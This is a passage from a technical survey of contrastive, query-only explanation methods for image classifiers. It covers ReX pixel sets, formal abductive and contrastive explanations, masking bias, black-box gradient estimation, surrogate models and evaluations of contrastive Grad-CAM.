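Their program goes down ReX's ranking one pixel at a time and submits two pictures to the network at each step. One shows only the pixels reached so far, and the other shows the rest of the image. The program stops when the network gives the first picture the label P with enough confidence and gives the second a different label. Checking the confidence requires score access.

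For the washbasin, the complete set gave the label a probability of 0.757, higher than the whole photograph did, and masking that set changed the label to "toilet seat". The adjustment pixels brought the probability back down to 0.60, although the network also labelled those pixels "washbasin" on their own. The 1-complete set covered 82 per cent of the photograph.

Kelly and Chockler ran the program on ResNet50, MobileNet and Swin-T (which is not convolutional), using about 4,000 ImageNet photographs and two other standard collections. It took about 6 seconds per image on ResNet50 and MobileNet and 16 on Swin-T. Sufficient sets averaged 2,173 pixels, or about 4 per cent of the image, while 1-complete sets averaged about 53 per cent. Much of the photograph outside a small sufficient set therefore still affected the network's confidence.

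In one example, ResNet50 labelled a photograph "ladybug" with a probability of 0.46. ReX found a small set of pixels sufficient for that label. Revealing a few more pixels changed the label to "eft", a young newt. (The paper gives the number of added pixels as 10 in one place and 20 in another.) Masking the complete set in the original photograph changed the label to "leaf beetle".

As the newt example shows, "sufficient" pixels are enough to produce the label when everything else is masked, but not necessarily when some of the surroundings are revealed. A classifier is called monotonic if revealing more of the photograph never makes it lose the label, and ResNet50 is not monotonic.

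### Who chooses the rival

Nobody specified leaf beetle as the rival label in advance. Hiding a necessary set of pixels can change the label from P to any other, so the user learns the rival only from the label the network gives the masked picture. The contrast is therefore open, and the explanation answers the question "why ladybug rather than whatever you would have returned without these pixels?"

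The rival class can be informative. When Kelly and Chockler masked the muzzle of a colobus monkey, ResNet50 returned "guenon", another monkey, which suggests that the muzzle separates the two species for this network. Most rivals in their tests were fairly close to P in ImageNet's hierarchy of classes. But a photograph that MobileNet had wrongly labelled "ox" became "moped", and few people would have asked why the network chose one over the other. Sufficient sets also have a hidden rival, which is the class the network returned just before step 5 revealed the last pixel.

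None of the work on ReX lets the user name Q, so the following is an adaptation. With score access, the conditions can compare P with Q alone:

$$\text{sufficient against } Q:\; p_P(x_S) > p_Q(x_S) \qquad \text{necessary against } Q:\; p_P(x_{-S}) \le p_Q(x_{-S})$$

These conditions depend on the sign of the logit margin, and one query supplies both probabilities. In the invented spoonbill network, we assume that masking a feature sets its response to zero. The bill is then both sufficient and necessary against the flamingo, because the spoonbill's whole lead comes from it, and the plumage is neither. Against the fox, either feature alone is sufficient, and only masking both removes the lead. The minimal sets therefore change with the rival, as they should. However, a third class might have the highest score in the masked picture, and the answer would then no longer concern the label the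 network returned.

With label-only access, the natural condition is that the network returns Q once the pixels are masked. Often no set of pixels will meet this condition, because masking can hide a spoonbill's bill but cannot add a flamingo's neck. Kelly and Chockler's definitions allow a way around this because the masking value can come from another image. If the mask were a photograph of a flamingo, a necessary set could be the smallest region that has to be replaced with pixels from that photograph for the network to return "flamingo". Goyal and colleagues did much the same with cells of feature maps, which required internal access. Kelly and Chockler's own experiments all use the same constant masking value.

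Work on explanations in formal logic already considers why an outcome occurred instead of a specific alternative. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) notes that its definition of a contrastive explanation is simple to adapt to a specific class. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) define several problems of the form "Why P but not Q?" that involve finding causes for both outcomes and comparing them. They work with logical formulas rather than image classifiers.

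### What a guarantee over all inputs requires

Logic-based explanations also make a stronger claim than ReX does. They come in the two kinds that Canizales and colleagues applied to concepts. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features $E$ that fixes the label whatever the other features are. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set $C$ that can change the label if its features take other values. For an input $v$ with the label P,

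$$\text{abductive: } \forall x\,\Big[\bigwedge_{i\in E} x_i=v_i \;\rightarrow\; f(x)=P\Big] \qquad \text{contrastive: } \exists x\,\Big[\bigwedge_{i\notin C} x_i=v_i \;\wedge\; f(x)\neq P\Big]$$

*Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) illustrates the definitions with a tiny network that has three inputs, each 0 or 1. The input to explain is (1, 1, 1). The network returns P whenever the third input is 1 or the first two are both 1. It returns the other class for (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0).

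| Kind of explanation | Minimal sets | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Abductive | {3} and {1, 2} | Fixing these inputs at 1 guarantees P |
| Contrastive | {1, 3} and {2, 3} | Setting these inputs to 0 gives the other class |

Each abductive set is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive sets, meaning that it shares at least one member with every contrastive set and would no longer do so if any of its members were removed. Each contrastive set is likewise a minimal hitting set of the abductive sets. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) shows that this duality is general, and *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) traces it to earlier research on diagnosing faults. The sets must overlap because, if an abductive set $E$ and a contrastive set $C$ had nothing in common, you could change the features in $C$ and leave $E$ alone.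 The label would then have to stay P because of $E$ and could change because of $C$, which is impossible.

The duality means that "why P?" and "why not something else?" can be answered from the same information. It also means that if changing one pixel alone can change the label, that pixel must belong to every abductive explanation. Bassan and Katz collect such pixels, and pairs of pixels, to calculate how much larger their explanation could be than the smallest possible one.

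ReX's sets are not guaranteed to have this property. If each pixel can only be visible or masked, a necessary set is the same as a contrastive explanation. (Kelly and Chockler state that contrastive explanations are equivalent to sufficient sets, but their definitions fit necessary sets, and a caption in their paper uses "contrastive" in that sense.) A sufficient set is weaker than an abductive explanation because it has to produce the classification only when all other pixels are masked. If the network is not monotonic, a sufficient set and a necessary set may therefore share no pixels.

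The difference lies in the words "whatever the other features are". Suppose an explanation fixes 100 pixels of a 28-by-28 image of a handwritten digit. Even if each of the remaining 684 pixels could only be black or white, there would be $2^{684}$ images to check. Someone who can only query the classifier can test a few thousand of them, and any of the others might get a different label.

A verifier is a program that can check $E$ without testing the pictures one by one. It uses mathematical constraints that describe the network's weights and its cut-offs at zero, and searches for an input that agrees with the original on $E$ but has another label. If it proves that no such input exists, then every input that agrees with the original on $E$ is guaranteed to have the same label. Writing the constraints requires access to the weights.

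Even with internal access, the problem is hard to solve in practice because it is NP-complete, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. Bassan and Katz used fully connected networks with only 40 hidden neurons in two layers. They chose the 100 digits on which the network was least confident and allowed an hour for each, but some runs did not finish. After the hour, their explanations for digits were on average at most 1.61 times as large as the smallest possible. The problem is much easier for simpler models. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that all the contrastive explanations of a decision tree can be found in polynomial time, but that method also needs access to the tree itself.

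Kelly and Chockler write that their explanations have all the formal properties of logic-based ones but need only queries. However, they prove only that the definitions are equivalent. An abductive explanation matches a sufficient set that must keep the label in every possible context, and their program does not test every context. If networks were monotonic, one query would cover every partial masking of the photograph, but the newt example shows that they are not always monotonic.

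An abductive explanation has to hold even for images that are mostly random noise, so it may include many pixels that make no difference among realistic images. For someone asking about one photograph, a few well-chosen maskings could therefore be more relevant than a proof. Someone certifying a medical device has more reason to want the proof, but no method yet provides one for networks of a useful size, with or without access to the network's internals.

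### Pictures unlike any in the training data

A more serious objection for everyday use is that masked pictures look nothing like the photographs from which the network learned, so its responses to them may reveal little about how it handled the original. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that correctly found a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out irrelevant parts of the scan, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. Masking biased predictions towards "healthy" in general. A method that hides pixels would therefore wrongly count those irrelevant parts as evidence for the tumour.

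A mask can also add evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that an oval region revealed on a plain background may look like a balloon to a classifier. Similarly, an insect-shaped hole in the ladybug photograph could have helped to produce "leaf beetle". Repeating the query with a blur or another colour would show whether the rival label depends on the mask. But blurring may not remove enough evidence, since Petsiuk and colleagues found that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings.

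The size of a sufficient set also depends partly on how a network responds to blank surroundings. In *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) ran ReX on 15 networks with the same 1,000 photographs. They acknowledge that virtually every masked picture was unlike the training data. The sets averaged between 5 and 8 per cent of the image for three ConvNeXt networks, about 14 per cent for three ResNets and 23 to 25 per cent for three Inception networks, all of them convolutional. The researchers suggest that very small sets may be a sign of overfitting, and that networks with large sets cope less well with masked pictures. On either reading, set size is not purely a measure of how much of the photograph the network used.

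Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that needs only the logits. Without changing the classifier, they learn a linear map, $z' = Wz + b$, that brings its predictions for masked pictures closer to those for the originals. This reduced the bias in most of their tests, sometimes by more than retraining the classifier on masked pictures did. They tested it on a vision transformer, not on a convolutional network. With 1,000 classes, $W$ would have a million entries, which makes overfitting a risk. The correction also has two conceptual drawbacks. Its training target is the original label even when the mask covers the tumour, and the resulting explanation describes the corrected classifier rather than the one in use.

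Kelly and Chockler's definitions already include another partial remedy, because they count a set of pixels as sufficient only if it keeps the label under several different maskings. A set that passed with black, a blur and a mean colour would be less likely to be an artefact of any one of them, but it would also tend to be larger and take more queries to find.

The objection also applies to the evidence for methods that use internal access, because Gu and colleagues, Iwana and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues all tested their gradient or relevance maps by covering pixels. Internal access still has the advantage that a map can be computed without submitting a masked image.

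### Counterfactuals from sufficient and complete sets

Masking works poorly when the evidence for a label is the absence of something. A brain scan labelled "no tumour" has no region that accounts for the label, and hiding parts of it will not show what the network would have classified as a tumour. In *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) address this without a generator, by taking evidence from scans in which the same classifier did find a tumour.

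They first run ReX on the training scans that the classifier labelled as tumours and store each scan's sufficient or complete set. To explain a scan labelled healthy, they find the most similar scan in this collection and list the pixel values in its stored set. They place a small rectangle on the healthy scan where the similar scan has its abnormality, move each pixel inside it one step towards the nearest value on the list, and query the classifier. If the label has not changed, they take a larger step. If the image becomes too different from the original, they start again with a larger rectangle. Finally, they smooth the edges. The search needs only the classifier's labels and a collection of scans it labelled as tumours.

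They tested this on 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that convolutional classifiers had labelled negative. With complete sets, the method changed the label of 85 per cent of the brain scans under a tight limit on how different the picture could look, and 67 per cent of the skin lesions under a looser limit. Under tight limits it did better than a diffusion model and a generative adversarial network, an older kind of generator. With larger changes allowed, both generators changed the labels of more skin lesions, but often by replacing much of the picture. The adversarial network also turned different scans into nearly the same one.

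Both tasks have only two classes, so they do not test the choice of a rival class. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues want the pictures to show the user what is enough for a label, even if it does not look like real disease. For example, a small bright patch that no doctor would call a tumour might be enough for the label "tumour".

Their claim that every change can be traced to evidence the classifier used is harder to accept. The method keeps the values of the pixels in the stored set but discards their arrangement, so it transfers a range of brightness or colour rather than the shape or texture of a tumour. Almost any bright patch in the right place might have worked as well. Taking the values from a healthy part of the same positive scan would have tested this, but none of their comparisons does so.

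## Estimating gradients and copying the model from its outputs

Someone without access to a network's internals can estimate its gradients by changing the input slightly and measuring how the scores respond. These changes are too small to hide anything, unlike masking, which removes evidence in large pieces. With enough outputs, an outsider can also train a second network to imitate the first and examine the copy's internals. How much of the original's internal evidence these methods can recover depends on what the interface returns and how many queries the outsider can make.

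### What the scores reveal

Anyone with the scores can compute the logit margin exactly, as $\log p_P - \log p_Q$. In the earlier example, logits of 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0 gave probabilities of 0.604, 0.366 and 0.030. The logarithm of 0.604/0.366 is 0.5, the gap between the first two logits. The calculation works even when P's probability rounds to 1, as it did for the axolotl, because a computer can still store Q's tiny probability accurately.

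A service that rounds its scores reveals less about them. With two decimals, the third probability above appears as 0.03, which could be anything from 0.025 to 0.035. The margin of the first class over the third could then be anywhere between about 2.8 and 3.2. Rounding loses more information about unlikely classes. In the invented spoonbill network, the fox has a probability of about two in a million, which appears as 0.0000 with four decimals. The outsider learns only that the spoonbill leads by more than 9.9 points, although the true margin is 13.

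If the service lists only its top few classes, the margin can still be computed exactly when both P and Q are listed. If Q is missing, its probability is at most the lowest one listed, which gives a lower limit on the margin. Q may also be listed for some altered copies of the photograph but not for others, which makes the margin hard to track across copies. The open margin, $\log\frac{p_P}{1-p_P}$, needs only the probability of P.

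A label alone shows that P has the highest logit but not by how much. The outsider could blend the photograph with a picture labelled Q and look for the point where the label changes. Each query halves the remaining interval, so 20 queries locate that point to about a millionth of the distance between the pictures. If no third class intervenes, P and Q have equal logits there, and the outsider can make small changes to the blend to see which ones switch the label to P or to Q. However, the network may respond differently to the same changes in the original photograph.

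### The price of a gradient

The simplest way to estimate a gradient is to change one input slightly and divide the change in the output by the size of the step. For the margin $M = \log p_P - \log p_Q$ and a small step $h$,

$$\frac{\partial M}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{M(x + h\,e_i) - M(x)}{h}$$

where $e_i$ changes input $i$ and leaves the others alone. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) uses this formula on a classifier with five inputs, which takes five evaluations besides the original one. A colour photograph 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 inputs and so needs 150,529 queries. At an assumed 10 milliseconds per query, that takes 25 minutes. With internal access, one backward pass gives all 150,528 derivatives for roughly the cost of three queries.

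Changing whole patches takes far fewer queries. A 14-by-14 grid has 196 patches and needs 197 queries, or about two seconds at the same speed. But the result for each patch is the sum of the derivatives of its 768 values. If brightening one edge of a bill favours the spoonbill and brightening the other edge favours the flamingo, the two effects can cancel.

Another option is to change all the inputs at once in random directions. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026) does this with two queries per direction and notes that the number of queries does not depend on image size. However, for a given number of directions, the estimate becomes less accurate as the image gets larger. If the margin is close to linear around the photograph, 5,000 random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions capture only about 3 per cent of the gradient's squared length on average. A pixel-by-pixel map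 based on this estimate would be mostly noise.

Rounding makes the one-at-a-time method even worse. Changing a single pixel slightly will usually move a probability by much less than 0.0001, so rounding to four decimals would make most of the estimated derivatives exactly zero. Larger changes spread over the whole picture are more likely to change the rounded probabilities.

### Gradients from noisy copies

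Cai and Wunder (2024), in *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting*, present GEEX, a method that estimates gradients from scores by adding random noise to the picture. If $f$ is the score to be explained and $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, drawn separately for each input, the estimate from $n$ queries is

$$\hat g(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x+\epsilon^{(i)})\,\frac{\epsilon^{(i)}}{\sigma^2}$$

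This is a score-function estimator, named after the derivative of the logarithm of the noise density (the "score"), which for Gaussian noise is $\epsilon/\sigma^2$. A pixel gets a positive value if the network's output tends to be higher in copies where the noise brightened that pixel. We can see why the formula works by replacing $f(x+\epsilon)$ with $f(x) + g\cdot\epsilon$, where $g$ is the true gradient. The first term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero. In the second term, the products of noise on different pixels also average to zero because the noise is independent across pixels. This leaves only each pixel's squared noise, whose mean of $\sigma^2$ cancels the denominator, so the result is $g$.

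With a limited number of queries, the first term does not average out completely. GEEX therefore also uses each noise pattern with its sign reversed, which cancels that term within each pair.

A gradient at the photograph itself can be misleading, because the gradient of a probability fades as the network becomes certain. The bill could then get almost no credit although it decided the matter. Integrated gradients, an internal-access method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the photograph. GEEX follows the same path using estimates. Each query picks a random point on it and adds random noise:

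$$x(\alpha) = x_0 + \alpha(x - x_0), \qquad \xi = (x - x_0)\circ\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f\big(x(\alpha_i)+\epsilon^{(i)}\big)\,\frac{\epsilon^{(i)}}{\sigma^2}$$

Here $x_0$ is the baseline, $\alpha_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\circ$ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry. (The published formula for the path has a minus sign after the baseline, which would lead away from the photograph.)

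The path makes the attributions complete: with enough queries, they add up to $f(x)-f(x_0)$. For a contrastive explanation, this total is the margin in the photograph minus the margin in the baseline. If the photograph favours the spoonbill by 4 points and a blurred copy favours the flamingo by 1, the pixels' attributions add up to 5 points. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) explains that the baseline sets this total and the path from baseline to photograph affects only how it is divided among the pixels.

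The estimate converges to the gradient of the average of $f$ over noisy copies of the input. Cai and Wunder's proof of completeness wrongly treats it as converging to the gradient of $f$ itself. For a single input with $f(x)=x^3$, the true gradient at zero is zero, but the estimate converges to $3\sigma^2$. The attributions therefore add up to a difference between two averaged scores. This matters little when the noise is small, but GEEX uses a standard deviation of 1.0 for images of digits and clothes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that equals the difference between black and white.

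### How close GEEX comes to the real gradients

Cai and Wunder gave GEEX, RISE and LIME 5,000 queries per picture. They removed pixels in the order given by each map and measured the average fall in the network's score as a fraction of the original score. A larger fall is better. One column shows the result of removing pixels at random.

| Images and what replaced the pixels | Integrated gradients | GEEX | RISE | LIME | Random order |
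|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, black | 0.943 | 0.947 | 0.910 | 0.865 | 0.309 |
| Clothes, black | 0.928 | 0.935 | 0.893 | 0.817 | 0.357 |
| ImageNet, blurred copy | 0.881 | 0.795 | 0.766 | 0.693 | 0.400 |
| ImageNet, random noise | 0.916 | 0.906 | 0.870 | 0.884 | 0.743 |

GEEX beat the other query-only methods in every test and slightly outdid integrated gradients on the small grey images. Cai and Wunder attribute the advantage over integrated gradients to sampling the path more densely. The noise may also contribute, because GEEX in effect combines integrated gradients with SmoothGrad, an internal-access technique that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Running integrated gradients on noisy copies would show whether GEEX's gradient estimates add anything beyond the effect of the noise.

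The digit and clothing images are also an easy test for methods that rely on queries, because they have only 784 pixels. Changing one pixel at a time would give a nearly exact gradient with 785 queries, so the budget of 5,000 would cover six points on the path. The ImageNet network takes 299-by-299-pixel images with 268,203 values, so the same budget allows one query for every 54 values. On ImageNet, GEEX did clearly worse than integrated gradients when removed pixels were replaced with pixels from a blurred copy. The methods were closer when the replacement was random noise, but removing pixels in random order already scored 0.743, which left less room for them to differ. GEEX's results approached those of integrated gradients as the number of queries rose.

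For ImageNet, Cai and Wunder also smoothed the noise so that neighbouring pixels changed together. This makes a query more likely to disturb a whole edge or texture, but it breaks the assumption that the noise on each pixel is independent, so the proof of completeness no longer applies to those maps. They acknowledge that smoothing trades correctness for usefulness.

This is still far fewer queries than computing integrated gradients by brute force would take. According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), the path needs 20 to 300 steps to bring the total within 5 per cent of its exact value. Estimating the gradient at each step one input value at a time would take at least three million queries for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph.

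### One set of queries for every pair of classes

Cai and Wunder prove that GEEX is linear, so the map for $a f_1 + b f_2$ is $a$ times the map for $f_1$ plus $b$ times the map for $f_2$. Taking $f_1=\log p_P$ and $f_2=\log p_Q$, with $a=1$ and $b=-1$, gives

$$\xi^{P-Q} = (x-x_0)\circ\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\log p_P(u_i)-\log p_Q(u_i)\Big]\frac{\epsilon^{(i)}}{\sigma^2} = \xi^{P}-\xi^{Q}$$

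where $u_i = x(\alpha_i)+\epsilon^{(i)}$ is the picture submitted in query $i$. Neither the pictures nor the noise depend on the classes, and with full score access every answer lists all the probabilities. An outsider who saves the 5,000 answers can therefore compute a contrastive map for any of the 499,500 pairs among 1,000 classes without another query. The equation is exact for any number of queries, because it only rearranges a sum. With internal access, covering every pair would take one backward pass per class at each step of the path.

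The outsider has to take the logarithms of the probabilities before averaging. Subtracting a map of $p_Q$ from a map of $p_P$ explains the difference between the two probabilities, which a third class can change. If adding a fox to the picture halves the probabilities of both birds, their difference also halves, but the margin stays the same.

Cai and Wunder's experiments explain single classes, though one example implies a contrast between two. For a picture labelled "trouser", GEEX and integrated gradients both marked the legs, and for one labelled "dress" they marked the bottom middle. Cai and Wunder infer that the network distinguishes the two classes by whether there is a gap between two bright areas. RISE's maps did not show this. The inference rests on maps of two different pictures. A map of the margin between the two classes for either picture would test it more directly, and the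 saved outputs would be enough to compute one.

A later method from the same group, which Cai, Ardoin and Wunder (2025) describe in *GEFA*, estimates gradients in a substitute space instead of on the pixel values, so it also works for inputs other than images. It gives unbiased estimates of Shapley values, a way of sharing credit that comes from game theory. *Fast Shapley Value Estimation* (2023) gives the definition:

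$$\phi_i = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\Big(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big)$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are present. The formula takes every order in which the features could be added and averages how much feature $i$ adds to the score. In the spoonbill network, if the score is the margin over the flamingo, the bill gets 4 points and the plumage gets none. Shapley values are linear too, so saved queries can again be used for every pair of classes.

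Kim, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI*, use a diffusion model to restrict the estimated gradient to directions that keep the image realistic. Their method needs only the network's outputs and produces both attribution maps and counterfactual images. This restriction reduces the number of dimensions to search, but it makes the result depend partly on what the diffusion model has learned about images.

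### A simple model around one photograph

Marco Tulio Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016. It approximates the network with a simpler model, or surrogate, that only needs to be accurate for altered copies of one photograph. LIME divides the photograph into segments of similar colour, hides random combinations of them and records the network's score for each altered copy. It then fits a linear formula to these scores, giving most weight to copies that resemble the original. Each segment's coefficient estimates how much that segment contributes to the score.

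For a contrastive explanation, the natural score to fit is the margin. In the invented network, suppose the plumage and the bill are the two segments, and hiding either sets its filter to zero. The margin over the flamingo is then exactly $0\times\text{plumage}+4\times\text{bill}$, where each word stands for 1 if the segment is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Fitting the spoonbill's probability works less well. With the four combinations weighted equally, the fit has coefficients of 0.56 for the bill and 0.09 for the plumage, and it predicts a probability of 1.02 for the whole photograph. The plumage's coefficient is above zero because the plumage raises the spoonbill's score relative to the fox's.

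In a real network the margin is not linear either, because later filters respond to combinations of features. If a curved neck counts as evidence only when there is pink plumage next to it, no single coefficient for the neck is right. Cai and Wunder also point out that the segments end at edges, even though networks use edges and outlines as features. The outline of a flamingo's neck could be divided between the bird and the sky.

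### Copying the whole network

A more ambitious surrogate copies the network for all images. The outsider submits a large collection of pictures, $x_1$ to $x_n$, and trains a new network to return the same probabilities. If $\tilde p_k$ is the copy's probability for class $k$, the training loss is

$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_k p_k(x_i)\,\log \tilde p_k(x_i)$$

An outsider who has copied the model can compute the copy's gradients, read its filters and switch them off without querying the original again. The outsider can therefore use all the internal-access methods on the copy, but the copy's gradients may not explain the original's classifications.

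A copy can closely match the original's outputs and still have different gradients. Suppose the copy's margin differs from the original's by $0.01\sin(1000t)$, where $t$ is the value of one pixel. The margins never differ by more than 0.01, but their slopes can differ by as much as 10. The training pictures also cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images, so they provide little information about how the original responds to changes that never occur among them. A copy could therefore have the same weakness as TIME's learned words, and rely on the water around the flamingos where the original relies on the neck.

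How often the two networks return the same label is therefore a poor measure of how well the copy explains the original. A better test is to hide the bill in a photograph, submit it to both networks and compare how much each margin falls. The outsider could use the copy to find many candidate explanations and query the original only to check the promising ones.

Cryptographers have gone further with very small networks and recovered the design and weights themselves. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, did this for convolutional networks with two convolutional layers, first from the logits and then from labels alone. For one network, with access to the logits, it took about 1.5 million queries and less than three minutes of computing. (A service that returned a gradient or a heat map with each label would reveal more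 per query.)

*Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) explains that such an attack recovers an equivalent network, because reordering a network's units leaves its outputs unchanged. The order of the filters does not matter for an explanation. Their scale can also differ, which would change the additions that Tariq and colleagues compute but not what each filter detects.

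These results do not yet extend to the networks most people would want explained. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), the fast attacks of this kind depend on high-precision arithmetic, typically 64-bit, and on small or simple designs, and they do not apply to the larger 16-bit convolutional networks examined there.

### Describing a class in words

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses queries to find out what a network associates with a class in general. The method needs only the probability that the network returns for the class, not photographs or the class's name.

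1. Start with a caption such as "a picture of a random object". A text-to-image model draws it, and the classifier returns the probability of the target class.
2. Compare this probability with a running average of earlier ones, and turn the result into a short instruction in words, such as to make small adjustments or to try a different subject.
3. Give the instruction to a language model, which suggests how to change the caption. A second language model rewrites it.
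4. When a caption scores well, draw each of its main words separately and keep the five that score highest. Repeat from the first step with the new caption.

The search stops when the network has returned the target class for ten pictures in a row, or after 1,000 rounds. Each round takes about 15 seconds on two high-end processors, so a difficult class can take more than four hours.

Carnemolla and colleagues tested 30 ImageNet classes on ResNet50. They measured how similar the five words were in meaning to the class name and to keywords from captions of the training photographs, and how well the words matched validation photographs of the class. The other methods read the network's weights, and two also used photographs.

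| Method | Class name | Training captions | Validation photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPDissect (weights and photographs) | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| WWW (weights and photographs) | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| DEXTER (weights) | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| UNBOX (scores) | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| Random words | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

UNBOX did well for a method with so little access, but descriptions score higher on these measures when they name the class. A method that returned only "snorkel" for the snorkel class would get a perfect score in the first column and reveal nothing about how the network recognises snorkels. UNBOX found that water, waves and sea animals often led the network to give that label when no snorkel was present. Carnemolla and colleagues note that such a discovery, though correct, lowers the similarity score.

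A test with a known bias is more convincing. In a collection of bird pictures where the background usually matches the type of bird, UNBOX used only queries to find "branch" for land birds and "water" for water birds. Carnemolla and colleagues then used these words to sort the training images and retrain a classifier. The retraining required access to the images, but it raised accuracy on the worst-affected group from 62.6 per cent after ordinary training to 88.6 per cent. Retraining with the true groups gave 89.9 per cent.

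The method works poorly when the evidence is hard to put into words. For the howler monkey, which often appears among dense leaves in ImageNet photographs, the search oscillated without converging. A network that relied on the texture of the leaves might not score any caption clearly above the others.

UNBOX looks for evidence for one class, so its words for "spoonbill" could include the pink plumage that flamingos share. Replacing the probability of P with the margin $\log p_P-\log p_Q$ would make the search contrastive, though Carnemolla and colleagues did not test this. Reversing the margin might return "curved neck", a feature that no heat map of a spoonbill can show. But the words would describe what separates the classes in general, so the outsider would have to edit the photograph to check whether they apply to it.

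### Filters that queries cannot identify

However many queries an outsider makes, they cannot distinguish two networks that always give the same outputs. The invented spoonbill network has one filter for plumage, with a response of 3, and one for the bill, with a response of 2. A second network could have an extra layer that adds the two responses, so that it has a mixed filter with a response of 5 and a plumage filter with a response of 3. The neck filter is the same in both. Suitable weights make the logits identical for every photograph:

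| Filter in the second network | Spoonbill | Flamingo | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumage and bill together: 5 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 5 × 0 = 0 | 5 × 0 = 0 |
| Plumage: 3 | 3 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × −1 = −3 |
| Neck: 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 3 = 0 | 0 × 0 = 0 |
| Logit | 10 | 6 | −3 |

In the first network, the bill filter supplies the whole four-point margin over the flamingo. In the second, the mixed filter adds ten points and the plumage filter takes away six. Masking the bill or estimating the gradient gives the same result for both networks, so an outsider would correctly conclude that the bill in the picture produced the margin but could not tell which filters were responsible. Liu and colleagues' attack has the same limit, because any method that recovers filters from outputs must assume something about the network's design to choose between equivalent versions.

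Internal access matters most to someone who wants to repair the network. An outsider could have edited the branches out of the photograph and resubmitted it to discover that they were part of the reason VGG-16 mistook a blackbird for a myrtle warbler. But they would have needed access to the activations to find filter 504 and switch it off to see whether the mistake disappeared.

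## Does naming a rival class change the explanation?

If Dennis Temple is right that explaining P is enough, an ordinary heat map for P already explains why the network chose P rather than a rival class. A map for "bull mastiff" that marks the dog's face seems to explain equally well why the network did not return "golf ball" or "minibus". Prabhushankar and colleagues computed contrastive maps of one photograph against all 999 other ImageNet classes, and most of the maps marked the same face. When the rival was a similar breed, the boxer, the marked region moved to the snout.

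The opposing view is that an ordinary map mostly highlights the object, which closely competing classes have in common. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a screwdriver that GoogLeNet labelled "screwdriver" with a probability of 0.49 and "syringe" with 0.38. The Grad-CAM maps for the two labels were almost identical. Contrasting the two classes highlighted the handle for "screwdriver" and the shaft for "syringe".

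These observations are compatible because they concern different rival classes. A dog's face presumably adds little to the logit for "golf ball", so subtracting that class hardly changes the map. The dispute is over whether, for close rivals, the new map shows how the network separates the two classes or merely looks different because of the subtraction.

### Keeping only the supporting regions

Wang and Wang tested this on photographs to which the network gave a second class a probability above 0.1. They kept the regions that a class's map marked as positive, blurred the rest and resubmitted the picture. They then measured the probability of that class relative to the other leading class, averaged over the photographs. For the second class this is

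$$\bar p_2 = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{e^{z_2}}{e^{z_1}+e^{z_2}}\right]$$

For each photograph, the fraction depends only on the logit margin between the two classes. The fraction should rise if the map shows what favours the second class over the first.

In one photograph, the network gave "northern fulmar" a probability of 0.731 and "black-footed albatross" 0.221. Keeping only the regions that ordinary Grad-CAM marked for the albatross lowered the albatross's probability to 0.013 and raised the fulmar's to 0.953. The map had marked most of the bird, which supported the fulmar more strongly than the albatross. Weighted contrast subtracts the other classes in proportion to their probabilities, and keeping only the regions it marked raised the albatross's probability to 0.835.

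Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the test with their own code and a VGG-16 network trained on 200 bird species. They blurred the same number of pixels for both kinds of map. The table gives the average relative probability of the class whose map they used.

| Class | Whole photograph | Ordinary map, positive regions kept | Ordinary map, negative regions kept | Weighted contrast, positive regions kept | Weighted contrast, negative regions kept |
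|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.428 | 0.858 | 0.271 |
| Second | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.402 | 0.759 | 0.199 |

The results are close to the original ones, in which the second class rose from 0.290 to 0.406 with the ordinary map and to 0.776 with weighted contrast. Replacing the blur with black or the mean colour made little difference.

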